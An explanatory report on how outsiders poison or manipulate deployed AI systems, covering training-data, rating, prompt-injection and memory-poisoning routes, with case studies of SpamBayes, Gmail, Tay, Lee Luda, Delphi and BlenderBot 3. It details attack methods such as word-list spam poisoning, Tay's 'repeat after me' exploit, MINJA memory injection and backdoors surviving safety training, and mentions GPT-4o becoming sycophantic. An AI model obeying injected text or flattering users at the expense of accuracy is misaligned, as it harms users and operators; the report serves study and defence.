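# Data poisoning and value manipulation of deployed AI systems by users: documented cases and what they mean for AI that judges people

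## How outsiders can change what a deployed chatbot does

People who use an AI system, or who only publish text that ends up in one, can sometimes make it behave in ways its maker didn't intend. They do this by talking to the system, rating its answers, publishing web pages and posts, and, more recently, planting notes in its memory. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had made it post abuse. Later systems take in far more text from far more strangers, and some of them now screen job applications, grade essays or help to review scientific papers. A person who can persuade a chatbot to break its rules may be able to influence a program that helps decide whether to shortlist them in a similar way. How worrying this is depends on what such tampering can change, for how long, and for whom.

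### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model completes it more or less at random. Over millions of sentences, training gradually adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it, until its predictions are good. The weights stay fixed while the model answers.

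*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes experiments in which researchers got language models to repeat training text word for word. These experiments qualify OpenAI's claim that its models keep no copies of the sentences they trained on. But even a memorised passage is not stored as a separate file in the model, so an engineer who learns that somebody planted it cannot simply look it up and delete it.

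According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the learning happens in pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the text comes from the open internet. OpenAI lists public forums, blogs and posts among its sources and uses filters to remove hate speech, adult content and spam. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the amount at trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant.

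Developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as example answers written by people. Next, they use preference tuning, which trains the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated answers less likely. Vassilev and colleagues present the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI used those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then generated answers to new prompts, and training adjusted its weights to favour answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model thus applies the raters' preferences and mistakes to many answers that no rater saw.

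The finished model is only one part of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *FALC* (2026), a study of how investigators might examine AI systems after an incident, sorts the surrounding software by when it runs. Some prepares the input before the model starts, some gives the model tools and memory while it works, and some filters the output afterwards.

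The software prepares the context, which is all the text a model reads before a given answer, including instructions, conversation, retrieved pages and stored memories. The context usually begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the service). A system prompt might tell the model that it is a concise financial assistant. With another system prompt, the same model will act as a tutor or a pirate.

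A chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark because the software gives the model the whole conversation again before each reply, not because the model has learned from it. The model's weights change only when the operator retrains it. Operators do retrain their models, using data they have gathered from the public since the last training.

### Four routes for an outsider

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control: the training data, the queries, the outside resources that a model processes, or the model itself. Members of the public rarely control the model. Anyone can download an openly released model and retrain it, but this affects others only if they adopt the retrained copy. The other three kinds of control give outsiders four ways to change what a deployed chatbot does: through training text, ratings, the live context and stored memory.

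Training text is the slowest route for outsiders to change a chatbot. Anyone who writes in a public forum may be contributing a little to a future model's pretraining data, and someone who wants to influence that model can try to contribute more. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to do this. Publishers of training datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace what the next downloader receives. Private conversations can also become training data. In OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company reserves the right to train on chats with the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opts out, but it does not train on business customers' chats unless they opt in.

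The attacker cannot see whether the text survived the filters or when a model trained on it will appear. If the attempt succeeds, the change is stored in the model's weights, reaches everyone who uses the model, and lasts until the operator retrains it. Further training of the existing model does not reliably remove the change. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors (trained-in behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) survived later fine-tuning and safety training. To remove the influence of particular data exactly, an operator has to train again from scratch or from an earlier saved state. Methods that need less computation adjust the weights to approximate the same result, with weaker guarantees.

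Users' ratings can affect the same weights more directly. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation may be used for training, and OpenAI applies this even to users who have otherwise opted out. Vassilev and colleagues include human feedback among the stages of training that can be poisoned, since developers may deliberately collect it from a large number of people. One rating among millions presumably has very little effect, but a tendency shared by many users can have a large effect without any coordination. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic (inclined to please the user at the expense of accuracy) and named user ratings as a likely contributor.

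An outsider's other methods don't change the model's weights. A user may argue or role-play with a chatbot until it stops following a rule in its system prompt, but this affects only that conversation. A third party can also influence the chatbot by adding text to a web page, email or document that it later retrieves. That text affects every user whose question leads the chatbot to retrieve it, for as long as it remains available, and those users may never see what caused the answer.

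Stored memory is the newest of the four. *MemPoison* (2026) describes long-term memory as a way around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. The software saves notes from one conversation and copies the relevant ones into the context of another, so a planted note keeps coming back. *ER-MIA* (2026) distinguishes this attack from an ordinary attack through the context by its persistence, which also makes it harder to detect. The note need not look like an order. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) catalogues ways in which outside content ends up in memory, including text that passes for an ordinary fact and text that gains importance through repetition.

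An assistant's memory commonly belongs to one account, so poisoning it harms only that account's owner, but the damage spreads when several users share a memory. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker can only send ordinary queries. It put false records into memory in 98.2% of attempts, and when a victim's query later retrieved those records, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. These figures come from research set-ups and may overstate how well the attack works in practice. *MemPoison* notes that many memory systems save only what looks important, which defeats simpler attacks, but it also presents a method for getting past that selection.

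The routes can be compared by their persistence and reach. Persistence is how long a change lasts, which may be for one answer, for one conversation, or until the model is retrained. A planted memory falls between the last two. Reach is whom the change affects, which may be the manipulator alone, some other users, or all users.

| Route | What changes | Persistence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Weights | Until the operator retrains the model | All users; with a backdoor, only those whose input contains the trigger |
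| Ratings | Weights | Until the operator retrains the model | All users |
| Live context | Context | One answer or one conversation; a planted page can act again each time the system retrieves it | The manipulator alone; with a planted page, users whose questions bring it up |
| Stored memory | Context of later conversations | Until someone deletes the note | The account's owner; others if they share the memory |

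The method anyone can use immediately mostly affects the person using it. To change the chatbot for everyone, an outsider has to get material through the operator's data collection and wait for the next round of training. Planted pages and shared memory are exceptions because they affect other people without any training.

### Data poisoning, prompt injection and value manipulation

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy supplies the standard definitions. In it, Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The attacker places material in that data to make the trained system behave as they want. Feedback poisoning is data poisoning carried out through user ratings.

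Prompt injection is text in the context that a model obeys as an instruction although the operator meant it as material to process. For example, a sentence in a web page might tell the chatbot to recommend a certain shop when the user had only asked for a summary of the page. According to the taxonomy, prompt injection exploits "the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt constructed by a higher-trust party", meaning that the software joins the two pieces of text end to end. Memory poisoning plants text in an assistant's stored memory so that it affects later conversations, and an attacker can use prompt injection to plant it.

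Vassilev and colleagues also count it as prompt injection when users type instructions that conflict with the system prompt. They call this direct prompt injection; the web page example would be indirect. The plainer definition fits the direct kind less well, because an operator expects users to give instructions and only wants some of them refused. The taxonomy uses a separate word, jailbreak, for a user's attempt to get around restrictions on what a model may produce.

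The reason prompt injection works is fairly well understood. A language model receives instructions and data together, as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues liken this flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which words typed into a web form run as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison can mislead defenders. A programmer can stop SQL injection by passing the typed words to the database separately from the command, but current language models enforce no such boundary. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed as a category, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports, and he wants defenders to concentrate on limiting the damage.

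Value manipulation means using deliberate input to make a system act against the values or rules its operator set. It is an outcome, unlike data poisoning and prompt injection, which are methods, and all four routes can lead to it. NIST doesn't use the term, but two of the attacker's goals in its taxonomy come close. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system work against its intended objectives and towards the attacker's. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use. A poisoning attack that only makes a model useless fits neither goal and is not value manipulation.

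The press often calls all of these things "poisoning", and researchers are not much more careful. *A Survey on Agentic Security* uses the word for both corrupted training and corrupted memory or retrieval, and even the NIST taxonomy puts "knowledge base poisoning", which leaves the weights untouched, under indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters because an operator can delete a bad page or memory the same day they find it, but may have to retrain the model if the training data is bad.

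### What counts as a documented case

Here, a system's "values" are the tendencies that can be observed in its answers and decisions, such as which requests it refuses, which opinions it states, and which of two equally qualified applicants it ranks higher. The word doesn't imply inner conviction. Tendencies show up over many trials, so one strange answer does not establish that a value has changed. They also belong to the whole system, not just the weights, since a new system prompt can quickly change them even if the weights stay the same.

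Six questions determine how to classify a reported case: what changed, who caused it, whether they meant to, how long the change lasted, whom it affected, and who is making the claim. The operator, rather than an outsider, may have caused the change by editing the system prompt or shipping a badly trained update. Intent matters because the NIST definitions assume an adversary. Millions of users can make a model more flattering by rewarding flattery, without any of them intending to change it. Calling that an attack would misdescribe the cause and how to fix it.

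How far an account of a chatbot's behavior can be trusted often depends on who supplies the evidence. A user's screenshot is weak evidence even when it is genuine, because it seldom shows the earlier conversation, the stored memories or the system prompt. OpenAI also notes that chance plays a part in every reply, so the same question can produce different answers. The company has the logs and training records, but outsiders cannot check what it says about them, and it may prefer to blame malicious users rather than its own carelessness. Independent researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times and publish how often the system misbehaves, but they usually cannot tell whether new weights or a new system prompt caused the behavior.

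## Spam filters and Tay: systems that learned from the public, to 2016

Email filters learned from the public long before chatbots did. A typical spam filter of the 2000s compared the words in a new message with those in older messages that people had sorted into spam and good mail. Spammers kept changing their wording, so whoever ran the filter had to retrain it regularly on recent mail, which anyone could add to by sending a message.

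### Poisoning a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how much damage a sender could do to a spam filter by poisoning its training data. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation retrains SpamBayes every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message. The organisation correctly files all of the attacker's messages as spam, which the attack depends on.

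SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from an adjustment that matters mainly for words it has seldom seen, the formula is:

score = s / (s + g)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and g is the share of good messages that contain it. A score near 0 means the word is typical of good mail.

Suppose the word "invoice" occurs in 100 of 1,000 good messages and 5 of 1,000 spam messages. Its spam score is 0.005/(0.005+0.1), or about 0.05, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing "invoice", and the organisation files them as spam. The word now occurs in 105 of 1,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.095/(0.095+0.1), or about 0.49. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so "invoice" no longer helps a real invoice reach the inbox.

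The scores of rarer words are easier to shift. In an inbox of 5,000 good and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 50 of the good messages and 5 of the spam starts with a score of about 0.09. If 101 attack messages contain the word, its score rises to about 0.68 and it begins to count against a message, even though the attacker sent only 1% of the mail.

To test the attack, Nelson and colleagues trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 messages from a public research collection, half of them spam, then added attack messages and had the filter sort mail it had not been trained on. An attacker would not know which words the victims' mail contained, so each attack message included a huge list of words. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, and it worked better because it included slang and common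 misspellings. With 101 attack messages containing the Usenet list in the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. The researchers thought most users would stop using a filter that bad.

The 1% figure understates how much text the attack required. In the Usenet version, attack messages that made up 2% of the mail contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. An administrator who looked at message size would have noticed them.

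A second experiment used much shorter messages because the attack targeted one particular email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. With 300 attack messages and an original inbox of 5,000 messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time. The experiment tested only 20 target emails, so the 60% figure is a rough estimate.

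The researchers also proposed a defence called RONI ("Reject On Negative Impact"), which trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter noticeably worse. In a small trial, RONI caught every message containing a word list and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not pick out the messages aimed at a single email, because that email had not arrived yet and so was not among the test messages. One contributor to the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adopting RONI, and Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

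### False reports to Gmail

Nelson and colleagues attacked their own copy of a filter, while Google later described attempts against a filter in use. Gmail's users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge quantities of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

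These spammers tried to get bad mail accepted, the opposite of what the SpamBayes attack achieved, and they used false labels instead of correctly labelled junk. This is an early form of feedback poisoning, and if it had worked, it could have affected Gmail users who had never seen the original messages. Bursztein gives no figures for how many false reports were made or how much extra spam, if any, got through. Unlike a laboratory experiment, his account shows that people tried this repeatedly on a large commercial system.

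### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to study conversation. The company already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that Microsoft was trying to find out whether such a chatbot would be as popular in a very different culture.

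Tay's website, which Snopes quotes, listed anonymised public data as its main source. Staff, including improvisational comedians, also wrote some material. The site said that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you".

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) later reconstructed how the trouble began, using posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board with a politics section whose users enjoyed provoking people. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00, and for nearly six hours its users goaded the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50, somebody on Twitter found that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions and proof that they worked were on 4chan. Microsoft afterwards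 called the whole episode a coordinated attack, but that description fits the last few hours better than the first few.

Tay's posts came to include praise of Hitler, abuse of feminists and a claim that George W. Bush was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft took the bot offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after launch, and deleted many of the worst posts. Tay had by then posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is roughly 100 a minute, too many for people to have checked each one first.

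Lee apologised on 25 March. He wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and tested Tay under various conditions, but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". The company took full responsibility and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, it accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the bot posted about smoking drugs, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and has not brought it back.

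### Whether users taught Tay its views

The usual account is that Tay learned its bigotry from the people who talked to it. Users poisoned Tay only if what they said changed how it answered other people. Reason (2016) reported the day after the launch that this had happened, and that Tay also repeated racist remarks on command. As support, it quoted one of Tay's developers, who had told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay made it smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". That quote describes a bot that adapts to the person it is talking to, so it doesn't show that one user's remarks changed Tay's answers to others.

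The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of text that users had told it to repeat, which required no learning. Each request affected only one answer, but that answer was public. In a screenshot with the request cropped out, it looked like Tay's own opinion.

Exploring Possibility Space originally claimed that text Tay repeated at users' request entered its language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after its author searched for an example and found none. IFLScience also attributed the offensive posts to parroting, but overstated the problem by blaming the lack of any filter for bigotry or abuse. Tay gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, and near-identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Some filtering was clearly in place, but it evidently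 didn't cover text that users asked Tay to repeat.

Tay also wrote offensive posts without being asked to repeat them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that it "was made up". It responded to Caitlyn Jenner's former name sometimes with praise and sometimes with a transphobic insult, and The Verge notes that nobody had asked it to repeat either. Within 15 hours, it also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism.

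These posts are the best evidence for the usual story, but they have other possible explanations. Tay may have picked up the material from users that day, or it may have had it from the start, because its main source was text that the public had written. Exploring Possibility Space interprets the Gervais reply as an ordinary failure of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, where Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appear together, and says the program attached them to the wrong man. A commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, wrote that it was really a search engine. Nobody has verified this, but a program that retrieves old posts would also produce bigotry and contradictions without having been taught either.

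Deciding between these explanations would require comparing Tay's answers early and late in the day to the same questions, asked from accounts that had taken no part in the trolling. If the later answers were worse, Tay had probably learned from the trolls. Microsoft could have looked for this pattern in its records, but it has not reported one in its public statements.

Those statements also differ in emphasis. On 24 March, the company told reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which supports the idea that Tay was learning. In another statement, quoted in The Root's *How Social Media Turned Microsoft’s Teen Chatbot, ‘Tay,’ Into a Nazi-Loving Racist*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In the apology, Lee said that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but didn't specify whether this was the repeat function,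 the way Tay learned, or a gap in the filters. The wording suggests one overlooked feature more than gradual learning, but a corporate apology is weak evidence for that.

According to Wikipedia, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the repeat function into Tay or Tay somehow acquired it. Exploring Possibility Space guesses that it was a fixed rule left over from development, and notes that ALICE, an older chatbot that worked from hand-written rules, had the same command. I think this is the likelier explanation, though the analysis was done without access to Tay's code, as it acknowledges.

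The record establishes that users got Tay to publish their words, which is value manipulation whatever the mechanism, but not that they changed what Tay would say to people who weren't involved.

### How incident databases classify the case

Security researchers have mostly treated it as settled that Tay learned from its users. In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* announced a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, released with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue later became MITRE ATLAS. Its *Case Studies Page* included Tay and stated that the bot used its conversations with Twitter users as training data. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that Microsoft had drawn on its experience with Tay for the project.

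This may be the strongest evidence that Tay learned from users, because Microsoft knew how Tay worked and helped to produce the catalogue. But it is a short summary without supporting logs or measurements. Tay could have collected conversations for training without learning much from them in its first 16 hours.

The ATLAS entry, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, makes the stronger claim that attackers used the repeat function to fill Tay's dataset with abusive language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users. Exploring Possibility Space withdrew essentially the same claim because it lacked an example, and the ATLAS entry doesn't give one either. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines this kind of attack as modifying the data or labels that a model uses. If Tay only echoed its users, the case doesn't meet MITRE's own definition and is closer to direct prompt injection.

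The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, classifies the same events differently from ATLAS, which names 4chan users as the attackers. Its entry, *Incident 6*, describes racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets "generated by the bot". One of the database's classification schemes records three kinds of failure: Tay did not behave as its designers intended, it behaved unsafely because of its environment or the input it received, and its operator could not adequately monitor or control it. Another scheme lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional".

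Software assigned the labels in that second scheme, which may explain some of the difference. The difference still affects counts of attacks on AI systems, because the same 16 hours are classified as a deliberate attack in one database and an accident in the other.

Recent publications still call Tay a case of data poisoning. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), write that Tay "learned on-the-fly" and that Twitter users poisoned it. They cite earlier publications for this and present no new evidence about the mechanism. They also point out that the culprits were ordinary people looking for flaws, with no special algorithms. INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists Tay first among its real-world cases of data poisoning.

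### What developers concluded about learning in public

Microsoft continued to support public experiments. Lee wrote that getting AI right requires repeated trials with many people, often in public, though he urged great caution. He said the difficulties were as much social as technical.

Tay's successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016 and stayed on social networks until 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft designed Zo to shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects, and to leave if the user persisted. This design could have prevented many of Tay's worst posts, whether Tay echoed them, learned them or had them from the start, but it would also have turned away users with harmless questions about religion.

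The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, thought Microsoft should have seen the problem coming. Twitter was full of abusive language, so a bot that learned to speak there would learn some of it. She wanted designers to ask during development how someone could use their product to hurt people.

Bursztein's advice from Gmail is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. Before a new version of a filter goes live, he recommends that developers compare it with the old version on the same mail and require it to pass a fixed test of known attacks and normal messages. He also advises never penalising anyone based on user reports alone, because people will turn any feedback system against legitimate content. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking.

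Most of these checks need time between collecting the data and using the retrained system. A chatbot that learns from each message as it arrives leaves no time for them. Microsoft now lists data poisoning in its guide to ranking AI security problems.

Waiting doesn't help much if nobody checks anything in the meantime. The organisation in the SpamBayes scenario retrained only once a week, and the attack still worked. A fixed test has the same weakness as RONI. It would probably catch an attack that spoiled the whole filter, but it could easily miss one that blocked a single company's bids, unless somebody had thought to include those bids. Chatbot developers face a harder version of this problem because users can ask about anything. Meta still faced it in 2022, when it released BlenderBot 3 to learn from public conversations.

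## Chatbots that screened what they learned: Lee Luda, Delphi and BlenderBot 3, 2020–2022

According to their developers, the public versions of Lee Luda, Delphi and BlenderBot 3 did not train on each message as it arrived. Trolls therefore could not change everyone's answers within hours, as many people believed they had done with Tay. They could still provoke bad answers in their own conversations, and a developer who wanted to train on those conversations later had to work out which users to trust.

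### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The chatbot played a 20-year-old student. The company counted 820,000 users before suspending it on 12 January 2021.

By then, users had shared many offensive replies from Luda. According to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), Luda wrote that it "really" hated lesbians and found them disgusting. The Independent reported that it also used a racist slur for Black people. People on Korean message boards also posted screenshots of sexual conversations with Luda and advice on how to make it a "sex slave".

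*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what users were trying to do. It covers 609 conversations that users posted as screenshots on a forum devoted to Luda, each labelled by three Korean annotators. In 300 of them, the annotators saw no attempt to test the chatbot. Another 109 were technical tests, and in 70 the user raised a social issue to see how Luda would react. In 59, the user was playing a dating game or "taming" Luda, which meant trying to shape its replies to their own taste. The rest were 51 cases of hate speech or harassment and 20 attempts to extract private information. People choose which screenshots to post, so these numbers are weak evidence about other users, but even on this forum about half of the conversations were ordinary chat.

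Choi and colleagues also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to identify the user's purpose in each conversation. It agreed with the human label only 38% of the time. It tended to mistake ordinary chat for testing, and it often labeled attempts to make Luda share a hateful opinion as technical testing. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these mistakes involved debatable cases. Still, a company that relied on GPT-4 to remove manipulative conversations from its training data would have lost many harmless conversations and kept some manipulative ones.

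The Korea Herald wrote in a subheading that users had "taught" Luda hate speech. In the same article, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that this was another Tay. He said that Luda did not immediately learn from users' conversations. The company intended to use hostile conversations as training material, with the first results due in the first quarter of 2021, but it suspended the service before mid-January.

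South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ruled on Scatter Lab's use of private messages to build Luda. According to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum think tank's summary of the ruling, the company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people who had used its earlier apps, one of which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. It also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database, and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

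Luda's replies were therefore sentences that real people had sent to each other in private. Its remark about lesbians probably came from a message somebody wrote before Luda existed. Users could influence which sentence Luda selected by steering the conversation, but that changed only the context, not the weights or the database. The regulator was investigating privacy and did not trace individual insults to their source, and the chief executive had an obvious reason to deny that users had corrupted his product. Even so, the evidence that Luda learned its prejudices from users is weaker than it is for Tay, because an official investigation of Luda found a mechanism that explains its replies without any learning from users.

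Scatter Lab's filtering failed, but its public apology obscured this by calling Luda "a childlike AI who has just started talking with people", which suggests that the chatbot picked up bad habits from the people it talked to. Interviewed by Chea (채, 2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, the chief executive said that Scatter Lab had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and had banned the biased and violent words that came up. Some 400 times as many people then used the public version, and they found plenty of ways to get a discriminatory answer without those words. He added that a sentence such as "I don't like that person" may be harmless or discriminatory depending on what came before it, which a list of banned words cannot take into account.

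Sources still disagree about how much private information Luda revealed. Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times that it had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab's chief executive told Chea that the company had stripped numbers and letters from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were composites or fakes. The regulator, however, found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. These claims may both be true if the chief executive was describing the response database and the regulator the training data. The company had also published 1,431 of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, and these contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

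The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, in April 2021. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court awarded users up to 400,000 won each in June 2025 because the company had not obtained clear consent, and the company appealed. Scatter Lab said it was training Luda 2.0 to write new sentences instead of reusing stored ones, and that three people were checking whether data was discriminatory. It also added software to detect abusive users and penalties for them, Asia Business Daily reported.

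### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, put Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action or a question, and Delphi returned a brief moral verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The researchers had trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Some of the situations came from Reddit, but paid crowdworkers made the judgements, so Delphi's training data had gone through more human processing than Luda's.

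A system like this has to be sensitive to wording. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. Visitors soon found that additions that shouldn't matter could also reverse a verdict. Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as okay if it made everybody happy. Presumably it had learned that making people happy counts in favour of most actions people ask about, and its training data had few examples where happiness shouldn't count at all.

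Doing this did not change Delphi's weights. Each reversal affected only one answer, and the next person to ask the plain question got the usual verdict. But a phrase that worked for one visitor would probably work for others, so someone who wanted a favourable verdict could copy the phrase from a screenshot.

In a preprint released with the demo, the researchers reported that people agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts. That figure is an average over test cases that were not written to mislead Delphi, but a visitor to the demo could reword a question until Delphi gave the answer they wanted.

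The researchers updated the model to reject more racist and sexist statements. They also made visitors accept a notice that Delphi was a research prototype and not a source of advice. In their peer-reviewed paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. They report that it handled unfamiliar situations better than ordinary language models did, but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also tested a hybrid in which explicit moral principles constrain the trained model's verdicts. In principle, a rule against killing could then override the model's verdict if a cheerful phrase in the question had reversed it.

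### BlenderBot 3's public trial

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 on a website open to adults in the United States so that the chatbot could learn from the public. Training would happen in successive large batches rather than during conversations, which gave Meta time to inspect the data first. *BlenderBot 3*, the technical report by Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), describes the chatbot in its title as one that "continually" learns and explains the batch training in a footnote.

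Between batches, BlenderBot could still store memories, such as a note that a user's cat was black.

Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could say whether the reply was inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or bad in some other way. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classified about 30% of participants, who accounted for 26% of conversations, as adversarial because they tried to trip up the chatbot or sent toxic messages.

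A conversation counted as adversarial if Meta's safety software had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of 25 messages, about the average for that group, two flagged messages were enough. Xu and colleagues call the cut-off relatively arbitrary. Somebody who swore twice out of irritation would meet it, so the 30% is not a count of people who set out to manipulate the chatbot.

Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages and found 0.6% of BlenderBot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. For users' messages, the figures were 4.8% and 23%. An adversarial conversation contained about 13 chatbot replies on average, so a rate of 2.4% means roughly one inappropriate reply for every three conversations. Adversarial conversations accounted for 29% of BlenderBot's replies but, at these rates, about 60% of the inappropriate ones.

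These were also the failures that remained after screening. A separate program checked each reply before the user saw it and replaced any it flagged as unsafe with a stock response. The percentages therefore apply to the whole system, and the model alone would probably have done worse.

The adversarial group's ratings were less hostile than their conversations. Crowdworkers agreed that 81% of the replies this group liked were good, compared with 92% in the standard group. They disagreed more often when users had marked a reply inappropriate, judging 50% of those replies good in adversarial conversations and 44% in standard ones. Some adversarial users may have punished good replies on purpose, but the similar figure for standard users suggests that much of the disagreement was honest. Xu and colleagues also concluded that much of the adversarial group's feedback was genuine.

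### Filtering out trolls

Meta's researchers had prepared for worse user data. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built SafetyMix, a test of how well a developer could remove bad labels before training. The task was to train a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, on labels supplied by simulated users. In the main experiment, half of these users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

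The filters all start with the same procedure, known as cross-validation:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a classifier on the rest.
3. Have this classifier predict the labels of the messages in the part that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for every part, so that each message gets a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
5. Compare each prediction with the label the user gave, and treat a disagreement as a sign that the user may have mislabelled the message.

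The classifiers in step 2 also learn from corrupted labels. They can still be useful as long as most labels are right, because the helpers' labels then outweigh the trolls'. When Ju and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to 50%, the final classifier did no better than guessing.

Filtering by example removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Filtering by user removes everything a person submitted if the share of their labels that disagree exceeds a set limit. The combined filter first removes everything from the users who disagree most often, then removes individual disagreements from the remaining users.

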